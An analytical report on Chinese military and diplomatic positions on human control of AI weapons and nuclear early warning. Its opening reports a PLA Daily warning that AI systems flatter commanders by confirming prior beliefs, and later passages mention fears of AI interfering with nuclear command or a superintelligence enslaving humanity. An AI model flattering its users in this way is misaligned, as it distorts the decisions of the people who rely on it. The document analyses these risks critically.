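A commander who approves every strike may still have little control if the software only repeats what the commander already believes. On 9 June 2026, PLA Daily published an article on AI sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the article called this a "severe threat" to command decisions. The article attributed the problem to how developers train the models, including the use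 of human feedback. It warned that the software could support choices a commander had already made, distort assessments and leave out alternatives, and that the likely results included miscalculation and collateral damage.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a commander thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a convoy is military, and asks an independent analyst who is right nine times out of ten. If the analyst also says that it is military, the chance rises to:

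(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.93

If the analyst is replaced with software that always agrees with the commander, its agreement adds no information, so the chance is still 60 per cent. A commander who gives the software's agreement the same weight as the analyst's will feel 93 per cent sure and will be wrong about four times in ten.

This warning is more useful than the general statement that people must decide, because it shows how a person can decide without being in control. Control requires knowledge, which a rule about who presses the button would not provide. Kong and colleagues worry about a slower version of the same problem, in which officers rely on AI for so long that their ability to command declines. Such officers might keep the right to overrule the software but have no good basis for doing so.

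The warning also differs from most complaints about reliability in the technical journals, where engineers mainly want more accurate software. It concerns the combined accuracy of the human and the machine, which depends on whether they make different mistakes. A more accurate model that learned to agree with its user might make the pair less accurate overall.

### Party authority or professional judgement?

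Foreign scholars disagree somewhat with the newspaper's writers about why the PLA wants human control. Metcalf argues that the PLA treats military ethics as a political matter guided by the Party, so its main difficulty with AI is "squaring the circle" between its desire for the benefits of autonomous weapons and the Party's demand for absolute control of the army. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) reviews official, military and academic sources and identifies three defining principles: the primacy of "Party-led human control", a preference for ethics based on national sovereignty over universal ethics, and the use of ambiguity to balance international cooperation with national security.

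On a strong reading of this principle, humans keep control of weapons mainly so that the Party keeps control of the army, and protecting the people a weapon might kill is secondary. That would be an important difference from the international debate, where concern for civilians is one of the main arguments for human control.

The reasons PLA writers give in public do not fit this reading well. Lim describes them as "strikingly professional rather than political", and Metcalf concedes that none of the sources on AI ethics discussed the Party. In a 2020 PLA Daily essay that Metcalf translates, Wu and Qiao complain that smart weapons spread responsibility among designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors, which makes it much harder to assign blame after a war. Specialists at the Academy of Military Sciences asked in 2019 how to set rules for unmanned vehicles when an algorithm holds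 "the power of choice", and also mentioned the danger of a superintelligence enslaving humanity.

Another argument for human control is the protection of civilians. Hong, who wanted people to hold the right to fire, pointed to the many civilians killed by American drones and appealed to the law of war. American examples are convenient for a Chinese officer, and the passage may partly be criticism of the United States. But Hong concluded that a human must control the weapon because distance from the battlefield weakens moral restraint, and that reasoning would apply to Chinese weapons too.

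Metcalf suggests that the authors may not mention the Party because its role is implicit. Every PLA commander already serves under the Party, so "the commander decides" might include the Party's authority. This is possible, but the omission could equally mean that the authors were thinking about something else. PLA Daily writers discuss Party control so often that Lim used it as one of the themes for selecting articles. An author who considered it the main reason for human control could have said so safely and would probably have benefited. The omission is therefore better evidence of what these authors think than an engineer's failure to include an officer in an equation, though the editors may cover political loyalty elsewhere in the newspaper.

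The two reasons would lead to different rules in some cases. For example, a warship might lose contact with headquarters while its drones are tracking an enemy vessel. The ship's captain can approve the attack if human control is meant to provide judgement and someone who answers for the result. But if it is meant to preserve the Party's authority, a captain who attacks without permission from above is nearly as worrying as a drone that does so.

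A Party that distrusts its officers might even prefer drones, because software that follows rules from Beijing has no political ambitions. The scheme that Sheng and colleagues describe, in which machines carry out rules set in advance, could give top leaders more control and operators less. This fits Lim's account of Xi turning to AI because he distrusts commanders. "Party-led human control" may therefore describe only who writes the rules, so evidence that the Party wants control cannot establish that a person approves each strike.

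Metcalf goes further and states that current PLA doctrine does not accept an operator handing control of a lethal weapon to AI. The article cites no doctrinal text for this, and the newspaper essays do not establish it. PLA Daily's editors would hardly have printed Sheng and colleagues' calm discussion of people leaving the loop if they had considered the idea forbidden, though they may have accepted it only as a prediction about the distant future and not as a proposal for next year.

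## What do Chinese writings on nuclear early warning say about error and human judgement?

Failing to discuss human judgement matters most in writing on nuclear forces, because one mistaken launch could kill millions of people and the missiles could not be recalled. Claims that Chinese writings leave it out are usually based on a review by Lora Saalman, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, of 904 Chinese-language writings on AI and autonomy.

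*Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman, 2018), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described most of this research as unsensational. The researchers looked for ways to improve military platforms that mostly already existed, and they rarely used phrases like "singularity on the battlefield". They worked at many kinds of institution, including the PLA National Defense University, the Academy of Armored Forces Engineering, the tactical-weapons division of a rocket manufacturer, and laboratories for fibre optics and networks.

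In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a book she edited for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Saalman (2019) listed the main subjects of the Chinese writings as fault diagnosis, training and simulation, and the processing of data from remote sensors. She thought that none of these was necessarily destabilising, and that better surveillance might even make China less nervous about a surprise attack.

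In her best-known finding, Saalman wrote that Chinese analysts are "much more concerned with false negatives", especially a stealthy precision strike that China fails to notice in time. American military analysts, by contrast, often worry about false positives, or alarms without an attack. In an interview with Gady (2018), *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China’s Nuclear Strategy*, she added that Chinese planners also recognise the danger of a false positive, for example if someone feeds false information into their systems.

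Saalman wrote in the SIPRI book that discussion of keeping a human in the loop in Chinese technical writings is "limited to non-existent". She had told Gady, more mildly, of a "relative lack" of such discussion in the technical and strategic journals she surveyed. She had been encouraged to hear a Chinese speaker at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, call a human in the loop necessary. But she doubted that a person would have time to intervene in a very fast exchange of strikes, in China or anywhere else.

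Neither statement includes a count, and the SIPRI chapter does not give its search terms. The sentence about the human in the loop cites only a 2017 conference paper on data links for drones. On China's worries about its early warning, Saalman cites a 2012 article that called for building a warning system faster, so its authors had an obvious reason to stress missed attacks. Like the RAND survey, the review also covers subjects, such as fault diagnosis, that do not obviously involve a decision about force. The review is therefore weak evidence of how Chinese officers would handle a warning.

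### Missed attacks and false alarms

An early-warning satellite detects the heat of rocket engines, but fires and sunlit clouds can also look hot. Engineers therefore choose a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches fainter launches but also produces more false alarms.

*A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology for Infrared Early Warning Satellite* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2020) reports that American satellites recorded more than 8,000 infrared events in 2014, of which 403 were missiles. The other events show how many hot objects a system has to sort through, but they were not necessarily false alarms, since operators or software may have dismissed them at once.

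Suppose that a system sees 8,000 harmless events a year and that a real attack comes once a century on average. The share of alarms that are real is:

(a × d) / (a × d + n × f)

Here *a* is the expected number of attacks a year (0.01), *d* is the chance of detecting one, *n* is the number of harmless events and *f* is the chance that a harmless event sets off the alarm. If the brightness of harmless events and of attacks follows two bell curves of equal width, with their peaks four standard deviations apart, three possible thresholds give these results:

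| Threshold | Attacks missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | One every four years | 1 in 52 |
| Middle | 16% | 11 a year | 1 in 1,300 |
| Low | 2% | 182 a year | 1 in 18,600 |

At the middle threshold, the system raises no alarm for more than 99.8 per cent of harmless events, but almost every alarm is false because harmless events are so much more common than attacks.

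The right response also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which the satellite does not measure. If the chance of an attack on a given day in a severe crisis is one in ten, an alarm at the middle threshold has about a 74 per cent chance of being real. An officer who knows the political situation can use that knowledge to interpret the alarm. But leaders who wrongly believe an attack is likely will find a false alarm just as convincing.

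### Why a nervous nuclear power might prefer a sensitive system

A country can miss a warning and still retaliate if enough of its missiles would survive a surprise attack. Suppose it has 100 missiles and thinks 20 must survive to deter an enemy. If an attack would destroy 60, the remaining 40 are enough. If better American sensors and weapons allowed an attack to destroy 90, only ten would remain, and the country would need to learn of the attack early enough to move some missiles or launch them. Li Xiang, a Chinese contributor to Saalman's 2019 book, describes a fear of this kind. He thinks AI could help the United States work out how China deploys its mobile missiles, which routes they take and where they would launch.

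The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. Sending mobile launchers out of their garages wastes some fuel and may frighten the opponent, who can see them leave, but nobody can undo a mistaken nuclear launch.

Early-warning counterstrike (预警反击) means launching after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they explode. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reports an American assessment from December 2025 that China has large radars and infrared satellites for this purpose. A country that launches on warning relies on its sensors alone, without the unmistakable evidence of an explosion, so a false alarm could lead it to start a nuclear war. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but it could break that promise while its leaders sincerely believed they were retaliating.

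This posture also leaves little time for judgement. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and detecting it, confirming the attack and passing on the order all use part of that time. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites research suggesting that in a nuclear campaign orders would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint command. This would save minutes but leave fewer people able to question the order.

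### What the early-warning engineers write

Li and colleagues, most of whom work at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan, devote their whole paper to false alarms (虚警). They warn that false alarms waste military resources, make the staff on duty less vigilant and affect decision-makers' judgement, and could even cause a mistaken counterattack with serious consequences. So Chinese engineers discuss the danger, but this passage is brief, and most of the paper covers noise, image processing and algorithms.

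Chinese writings on nuclear early warning describe several false alarms. In 1979 technicians mistakenly fed a simulated Soviet attack into the American warning system. In 1980 a faulty computer chip made the same system report randomly changing numbers of incoming missiles. In 1983 a new Soviet satellite system registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as an American attack. In 1990 an American satellite misidentified a B-52 bomber as a missile, a few hours before Iraq launched a real one.

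The 1983 case is famous mainly because the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. One of his reasons was that the system showed only five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to involve far more. Li and colleagues explain the role of sunlight and clouds but do not mention Petrov. Engineers don't particularly need to mention him to explain why a satellite failed, so we can infer little from the omission about their view of human judgement. His reasoning might also be less useful to a Chinese officer who fears a small precision strike, which could involve only five missiles.

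Some of the remedies in the paper reduce both kinds of error. A simple algorithm decides which bright spots are targets in each image and then tracks them. A more elaborate one, called "track before detect", follows every candidate through several images before it decides. According to Li and colleagues, it misses fewer targets and raises fewer false alarms under the same conditions. In the example above, it would move the two bell curves further apart. But it needs much more computing power and memory and has difficulty running in real time, which is a serious drawback once missiles are in flight.

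The engineers also propose software that learns to recognise false targets from records of fires, reflective ground, weather and satellite orbits. The software would classify anything that crossed the alarm threshold. If something looked like a false target, the system would display a prompt to help the operators judge it (辅助作战人员进行判别). The design therefore includes a human operator, though neither the operator nor the prompt appears in the abstract.

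As described, however, the prompt appears only when the software classifies the alarm as false. An operator who sees no prompt could take this as confirmation of an attack, even though the software may never have processed that kind of cloud. Li and colleagues do not discuss this problem, or how an operator's doubts would reach the people who decide on retaliation.

### Two sensors or one verdict

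The American safeguard against false alarms is "dual phenomenology", which requires two different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radar, to confirm a missile attack before the United States retaliates. Suppose a radar checks every alarm from the middle threshold in the table, wrongly confirming one false alarm in 1,000 and overlooking one real attack in 20. False alarms would fall from 11 a year to about one every 90 years, and roughly four in ten confirmed alarms would be real. But the share of missed attacks would rise from 16 to 20 per cent, and officers would have to wait until the missiles came into the radar's view. Both drawbacks would matter greatly to a force that fears a disarming strike.

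Richter and Tom think that China probably lacks this safeguard, though it has the sensors for it. They note that Chinese researchers want to fuse data from different sensors into a single assessment. Researchers from units linked to the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang, for example, tried to make ballistic missile recognition faster and more automatic. Fusing the data can make it hard to trace which sensor detected what. This matters because, as Li and colleagues note, officials checked the original data to establish that the 1979 alarm was false.

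A good fusion method, which combines all the measurements, can miss fewer attacks than a rule that requires both sensors to agree, for the same number of false alarms. But a fault in the shared software could corrupt all the data at once. The two-sensor rule has the same weakness if both sets of data pass through one computer before anyone sees them.

The papers on fusion are also doubtful evidence about nuclear retaliation. Research on "ballistic missile target recognition" (弹道导弹目标识别) often aims to help interceptors distinguish warheads from decoys. Richter and Tom similarly think that Chinese work on detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft serves air and missile defence. They also concede that a country can fuse its data and still require two sensors to agree.

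They also suggest that the PLA prefers technical remedies for false alarms to political or regulatory ones, which might slow its reaction. Most of the specific Chinese proposals they found were technical, including one for combining several scans before raising an alarm. But these proposals appeared in engineering journals, and secrecy would probably keep any rules for confirming an attack from being published.

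Other evidence in Richter and Tom's article fits the PLA's preference for speed better. The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* calls for rapid response and high alert but says very little about false alarms. A director at the Rocket Force's equipment research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. However, those measures may have had nothing to do with confirming an attack, and could have been anything from extra passwords to a second officer's approval. Richter and Tom say it is difficult to assess with high confidence whether China requires confirmation from two kinds of sensor.

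### What the strategists write

Writers on strategy and international security discuss misjudgement and human authority more directly. A July 2021 article in PLA Daily used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. A piece in the same day's paper, probably the same article, warned that drone swarms could threaten China's nuclear forces. If it was the same article, its author was worried about both false alarms and missed attacks. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua University, argued that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Richter and Tom plausibly read this as indirect criticism of China's own posture, though Zhou's explicit target was the Biden administration.

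Some Chinese experts hope that AI will reduce error. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes their argument that software could screen incoming data and separate real warnings from false ones, giving leaders more time. Leaders could use that time to check the warning, but they would have no more time to think if military planners built the saving into a faster launch procedure.

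Others doubt that the software would be reliable. One Chinese observer in the China Brief survey considers the shortage of good training data especially serious in the nuclear field. Engineers can collect thousands of examples of fires and clouds but have no recording of a nuclear missile attack. They have to use test launches and simulations, which might not resemble a real attack. Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology also worry about deepfakes, such as a forged video of a foreign leader that misleads intelligence officers during a crisis.

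*Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023), a collection of translated passages with commentary, contains the most direct warning about early warning systems. One Chinese author writes that with "intelligent early warning" it is hard for anyone to intervene and stop a false alarm, which greatly increases the risk of misjudgement. Another argues that people are unlikely to believe an AI system that cannot explain its instructions. Officers may therefore ignore such a system even when it is correct.

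Accountability gets less attention in the nuclear context. In their clearest passage on the subject, Su and Yuan ask who would be responsible if a fully autonomous weapon broke the laws of war, but they are discussing autonomous weapons in general and the duty to spare civilians. In her 2026 survey, Saalman lists complicated accountability among Chinese experts' worries, along with escalation and the misuse of nuclear weapons. She also cites Lu Chuanying, a former head of a research centre on internet governance, who fears that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would make people doubt the systems' decisions in an emergency.

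Su and Yuan see what seems to be a "general consensus" that AI should only assist in strategic command and that people should make the final decision. They found this view among policy experts, academics and some PLA officers writing unofficially. One of the translated authors goes further and wants the nuclear powers to ban AI from nuclear command and control altogether.

Another passage does not fit well with the consensus on human control. Its author says it is technically possible to build more autonomous launchers and strengthen the "autonomous strike capability" of nuclear weapons, and lists reliability, legal and moral opinion, and the military's trust as the obstacles. The author may only be describing what any nuclear power could do. Su and Yuan note that Chinese discussion of AI in nuclear command concentrates on competitors, so the consensus may partly be about how America and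 Russia should behave. They also chose the passages to illustrate particular propositions, so their collection cannot show how common each view is.

Xi and Biden endorsed the rule that people make the final decision in 2024, but even a firm rule of this kind could let software choose which alarms those people see, as in the air-defence example. If the software dismissed 180 of 182 alarms in a year, the leader might never know about those 180. An officer who reviews some of the dismissed alarms and can tell the leader how often the software has been wrong would add more to human control than another approval step at the end.

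It is unclear how much AI China's early-warning system already uses. In the summary of her 2026 survey, Saalman says that China has integrated AI-enabled functions into radars, early-warning platforms, missiles and bombers. In the main text she is more cautious, writing that AI "would" help the DF-26 missile hit moving ships and that two types of bomber "may" have some AI. On early warning, she cites a report that the Air Force Early Warning Academy has worked on predicting the paths of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on their way to the target. She also mentions a 2020 military contract for an AI-based "early warning platform", but that platform was for detecting cyber threats.

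## What do official Chinese policy and doctrine say about human control?

The Chinese government has repeatedly called for human control of weapons, sometimes in stronger words than the United States uses, but it has been much less clear about which weapons it means. It has proposed banning only a very unusual kind of autonomous weapon, which few armies would want, and has published no rules on how the PLA should keep control of other autonomous weapons. Most of its statements are in diplomatic papers written for foreign governments.

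### From a treaty to a ban on use

Governments discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In December 2016 China supported a legally binding protocol on the use of LAWS, similar to the one on blinding lasers. Its next position paper, in April 2018, left this out and mentioned only the need to consider how general legal norms apply, according to Lawfare, an American website on law and security.

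A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation in Geneva announced that it wanted a new protocol after all "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". That same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, as Kania pointed out in CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018).

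The two announcements were compatible, because the delegation had stressed that the ban would cover only use. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018) likewise lists China as favouring a ban on use but not on development or production. Under such a treaty the PLA could design, build and store autonomous swarms, but could not use them in battle.

### Five features and an abort button

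In the 2018 paper China also defined LAWS by five features, which Qiao-Franco and Bode call a "somewhat narrow" definition in a passage that the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* reproduces:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or another means, to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
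- Indiscriminate effects: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Suppose a loitering munition circles over a road, recognises military vehicles with a neural network that does not change after launch, chooses one and dives. An operator watches by video and can abort the attack. Many people would call this an autonomous weapon because software chooses the target. The table compares it with a similar munition that loses all contact after launch and with an ordinary landmine.

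| Feature | Munition with an abort button | Munition without contact | Landmine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No, because the operator can intervene | Yes | Yes, if a mine has a "task" |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effects | No, it looks for military vehicles | No | Yes |
| Evolution | No | No | No |

The munition with the abort button has only one of the five features, and a weapon must have all five to count as a lethal autonomous weapon. China might dispute whether the munition has the second, since an operator who never presses the button has not intervened, but the button still gives the operator some control. Even without the button, the munition would fall outside the definition because it selects its targets and learns nothing new in flight.

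The definition also does not require that an operator have time to use the button. If a munition starts its dive a kilometre away and flies at 50 metres a second, the operator has 20 seconds to stop it. If ten dive at once, the operator has two seconds for each, but all ten still have a means of termination.

Of the five features, evolution is the one the fewest weapons would have. Commanders want to know what a weapon will do, so an army has little reason to buy one whose abilities grow in unexpected ways. China, or any other country, would therefore give up very little under a ban on weapons with all five features.

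Chinese delegates have rejected the criticism that their definition is narrow. China's best argument for it is practical. Its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) later argued that broader talks lead to more disagreement among governments and make any outcome less likely. That is a fair point about a forum that works by consensus. China also cites the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for the ban, but those lasers were practical weapons that armies could have bought, so the countries that banned them gave up something useful.

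### Acceptable and unacceptable weapons

China's 2022 paper kept the five features but used them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which a treaty could prohibit. Under this scheme, other autonomous weapons can be "acceptable", and governments should regulate them. This was a real change, because the munition with the abort button fell outside the 2018 definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, while the 2022 scheme has a category for it. China also wrote of prohibiting "such weapons systems", where earlier it had written only of prohibiting their use, but it did not say whether the treaty would forbid developing them.

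The standard for acceptable weapons requires that they always be under human control, that people be able to suspend them "at any time", and that they comply with humanitarian law, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. A weapon that nobody can recall would not meet this standard, nor would one whose operator loses the radio link.

The munition without contact fits neither category, because it lacks two of the five unacceptable features but nobody can suspend it. The same is true of the loitering munitions that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology simulated in 2024, since the scenario assumes that they cannot communicate. China says that the features of an unacceptable weapon are "not limited to" these five, which would let it add the simulated munitions to the list, but it proposes a ban only for weapons that have all five.

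China also leaves open which links in the kill chain need a person. It argues that autonomy outside the chain, as in a reconnaissance drone, raises no humanitarian concern, and that a weapon with autonomy at "certain links" in the chain is not necessarily indiscriminate. Both claims are reasonable. However, a missile that steers itself towards a target an officer has chosen is quite different from one that chooses the target, and China doesn't specify whether a person must make that choice.

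China also wants "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout a weapon's life. Testing the software and approving a strike both involve such interaction, so a government could satisfy this wording without requiring a person to approve individual strikes. Finally, China wants each country to decide on its own measures according to its "national situation", so China and other governments would have no common rule to check each other against.

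### "Relevant weapon systems"

China set out its broader position in December 2021, in a paper on military AI for the CCW's sixth review conference. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, called it the country's first proposal for regulating military AI and said it covered research, development, deployment and use (Xinhua, 2021). In the paper, China called for human control of "relevant weapon systems", a phrase that has appeared several times since. The phrase could mean all weapons, those that use AI, or those a government considers risky.

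The most specific commitment came in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It applies only to that decision and does not mention early warning, target selection or missile guidance after launch. Saalman points out that China's definition of "human control" is still unclear, and that outsiders know too little about Chinese nuclear command to tell at which stages it would apply.

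A year later, on 27 November 2025, the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control that returned to the general wording, referring to human control of "relevant weapon systems" without a specific promise about nuclear weapons. Saalman reads this as a sign that China's posture is ambiguous and could change. The omission is somewhat significant because the white paper also discusses China's nuclear forces, including early warning, command and control, and "rapid response", and could easily have repeated the 2024 commitment there.

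But the general promise could include the specific one, if nuclear weapons count as relevant. China may also have seen no reason to repeat a joint statement with a president who had left office. It has not renounced the statement, so the white paper is better evidence that China prefers flexible wording than that it wants to let software launch nuclear missiles.

In March 2026, defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026) reports that he also warned against leaving life-and-death judgements to algorithms. Taken literally, this goes further than the 2022 paper. A munition that chooses its own target makes a life-and-death judgement even if it has an abort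 button, so Jiang's warning would apply to a weapon that China's diplomats could call acceptable.

Jiang was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. A spokesperson criticising a rival has little reason to add the exceptions that China's own forces might need. His statement still has some value because it comes from the defence ministry, not only diplomats, and other governments can quote it back to China.

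### What Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen

Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the two governments described the result differently. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That account does not call this an agreement and has no specifically military wording.

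Bessent's descriptions also vary. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first refers to "any military decisions" and later says that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would require much less, since an officer who orders a swarm to attack an island is involved in launching the operation even if software then chooses every target.

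Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration on peace in Shenzhen that day. Croucher (2026) lists its subjects in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. They include nuclear war, United Nations reform and refined fuel, but not AI. The Chinese government has endorsed human control of AI at the highest level, but the claim that Xi agreed to a rule on military operations rests on an American account.

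### International summits and the UN talks

Outside the UN, governments have held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Sources conflict on whether China endorsed the "Call to Action" from the first, held in The Hague in February 2023. Saalman writes that China did not join the 58 signatories, but news reports at the time named it among the supporters. The text was not legally binding, so even a confirmed signature would reveal little about PLA rules. The disagreement matters mainly for claims that China has always declined to endorse REAIM documents, or that it changed its position after 2023.

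China did not endorse the "Blueprint for Action" that 63 countries supported at the second summit, in September 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither China nor the United States joined the declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, explained China's idea of "human-centered" military AI and urged countries to be prudent. China's refusal to sign is therefore weak evidence that it objects to human control, since a government may refuse because it dislikes the forum, the other signatories or another paragraph of the text.

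China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted that November, called the CCW the most appropriate forum for discussing LAWS and supported further work by the expert group. Any participant in that forum can block an agreement, which suits a country that wants to shape the rules or delay them. China has also supported the idea of binding rules there. According to Saalman, it argued in 2024 that a legal instrument is needed to sort autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

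The talks have moved slowly. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the head of the UN's disarmament research institute urged the two countries to discuss military AI directly while global rules were stalled. The convention's seventh review conference was due in 2026, and China had asked governments to use it to decide "on the way forward", but did not suggest a date for finishing a treaty.

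### The textbook that comes closest to doctrine

The 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* is a more promising source for the PLA's own thinking, because Chinese officers study it and it was not written for a meeting in Geneva. According to Mayer, it treats intelligentised warfare as the main form of future conflict and relies on machine intelligence and human-machine collaboration to reach better decisions sooner than the enemy. It acknowledges that units need flexibility, but mostly presents AI as a way to speed up centralised command rather than to delegate decisions to subordinates.

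"Centralised command" leaves people in charge, but the phrase refers more to generals than to the operators of weapons. It doesn't establish that a person approves each strike. If AI lets a headquarters follow every drone and send it a target within seconds, senior commanders gain control while a local officer may lose the chance to object.

Mayer's article is a weak basis for firm conclusions. It is five pages long, including references, and its author is a doctoral student in business administration. For the point about centralised command, Mayer cites an article by the American scholar Taylor Fravel rather than the textbook. Fravel's article is dated 2022 in the text and 2020 in the reference list. A full English translation of the textbook has been available since January 2022, so other researchers can check such claims against it.

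Mayer also concludes that the PLA faces fewer ethical restrictions than Western forces and could therefore field immature AI sooner. That may be right, but Mayer compares published Western policies with a Chinese military that publishes very little, so the comparison shows only that the PLA has fewer public restrictions. Wuthnow describes the series as teaching material, which implies that even an explicit sentence in the book about who may fire would show what officers learn, and an operational order could still differ.

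### Is there a Chinese Directive 3000.09?

The United States published Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also generally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Some weapons are exempt from these reviews, such as supervised systems that defend a base against sudden attack, and the Pentagon can waive them in urgent cases.

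The directive lets outsiders see who has to review a weapon and by what standard, though it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. No public Chinese counterpart seems to have appeared since Kania noted the lack of one in 2020. Saalman's February 2026 summary of Chinese norms mentions UN papers, a white paper and a 2023 initiative on AI governance, but no directive to the PLA.

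The PLA may have an unpublished directive, so the absence of a public one is weak evidence that Chinese designers work without rules. It is much stronger evidence that the PLA lacks outside accountability, because foreign governments, journalists and Chinese citizens cannot hold it to a rule they cannot read.

The two policies treat the munition with the abort button differently. Under the American directive, it is an autonomous weapon even though the operator can override it, so it would normally need a senior review unless an exemption applied. Under China's 2022 scheme, it is an acceptable weapon if people keep control of it and it complies with the law. The Chinese government would then decide which measures to apply, but it has not described them.

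The munition that loses contact, however, would fail the Chinese standard, which requires that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. American reviewers could in principle approve it if they thought a commander had exercised enough judgement before launch. On paper, the Chinese standard therefore requires more operator control after launch, but the American standard is clearer about who enforces it.

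American policy calls for "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of conventional weapons. Saalman notes that this could cause problems for a missile that can carry either kind of warhead, because the required standard would depend on which one was loaded. China uses "human control" for both, which avoids the problem, but only because the phrase is so general.

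American policy may also change. Saalman observes that the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan put competitiveness ahead of regulation, and that the administration had not published a nuclear posture review. The 2023 directive is a useful benchmark for what a military can publish about its rules, but it does not guarantee how American forces will behave.

### Diplomats, soldiers and industry

Qiao-Franco and Bode offer an explanation for why China supports a ban but defines the banned weapons so narrowly. They argue that competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy each produce a different idea of how far humans should control machines, and that these ideas influence China's position on LAWS in conflicting ways.

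The 2022 paper reflects several of these pressures. In it, China says it wants to protect civilians, as is usual in disarmament diplomacy. It also defends "legitimate defense capabilities" and warns that broad prohibitions could restrict the peaceful use of the same technologies. For example, software that helps a delivery drone recognize and avoid lorries could be modified to help a munition target them, so a company that sells the drone software may worry about rules on weapons.

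Other scholars see China's ambiguity as more calculated. Kania wrote in 2018 that it was strategic and that China appeared to want to keep its options open, and Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson also consider it strategic. Either explanation could account for what happened on 13 April 2018. Beijing may have meant to advance its diplomacy and its drone programme together, or the air force and the delegation in Geneva may each have been doing their ordinary work without consulting each other.

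Internal drafts would help settle the question. If an early version of the definition had three features and the military added two, that would support the idea of competing institutions. If the diplomats chose all five from the start because they knew no Chinese weapon would qualify, calculation would be the better explanation. Without such drafts, Qiao-Franco and Bode's account has the advantage that it doesn't require every Chinese institution to follow one concealed plan. But both explanations could be true, since leaders may find it convenient to leave a disagreement between ministries unresolved.

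### What Chinese experts tell American ones

Unofficial talks provide a little more detail. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened American and Chinese experts to discuss AI in national security. In September 2026 Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which an American and a Chinese author each consider steps their countries could take on acceptable uses of the technology. The article is useful because the Chinese author addresses American readers directly, but it does not represent a commitment by either government.

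That month, experts in a US-China dialogue also urged both governments to prepare for dangerous incidents involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). They worried that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation, leaving Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports that the proposal builds on the 2024 principle about nuclear weapons.

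Later in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They had already agreed in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Tsinghua CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). The channel could help a leader find out whether an attack was deliberate, but it would not require anyone to approve a strike beforehand.

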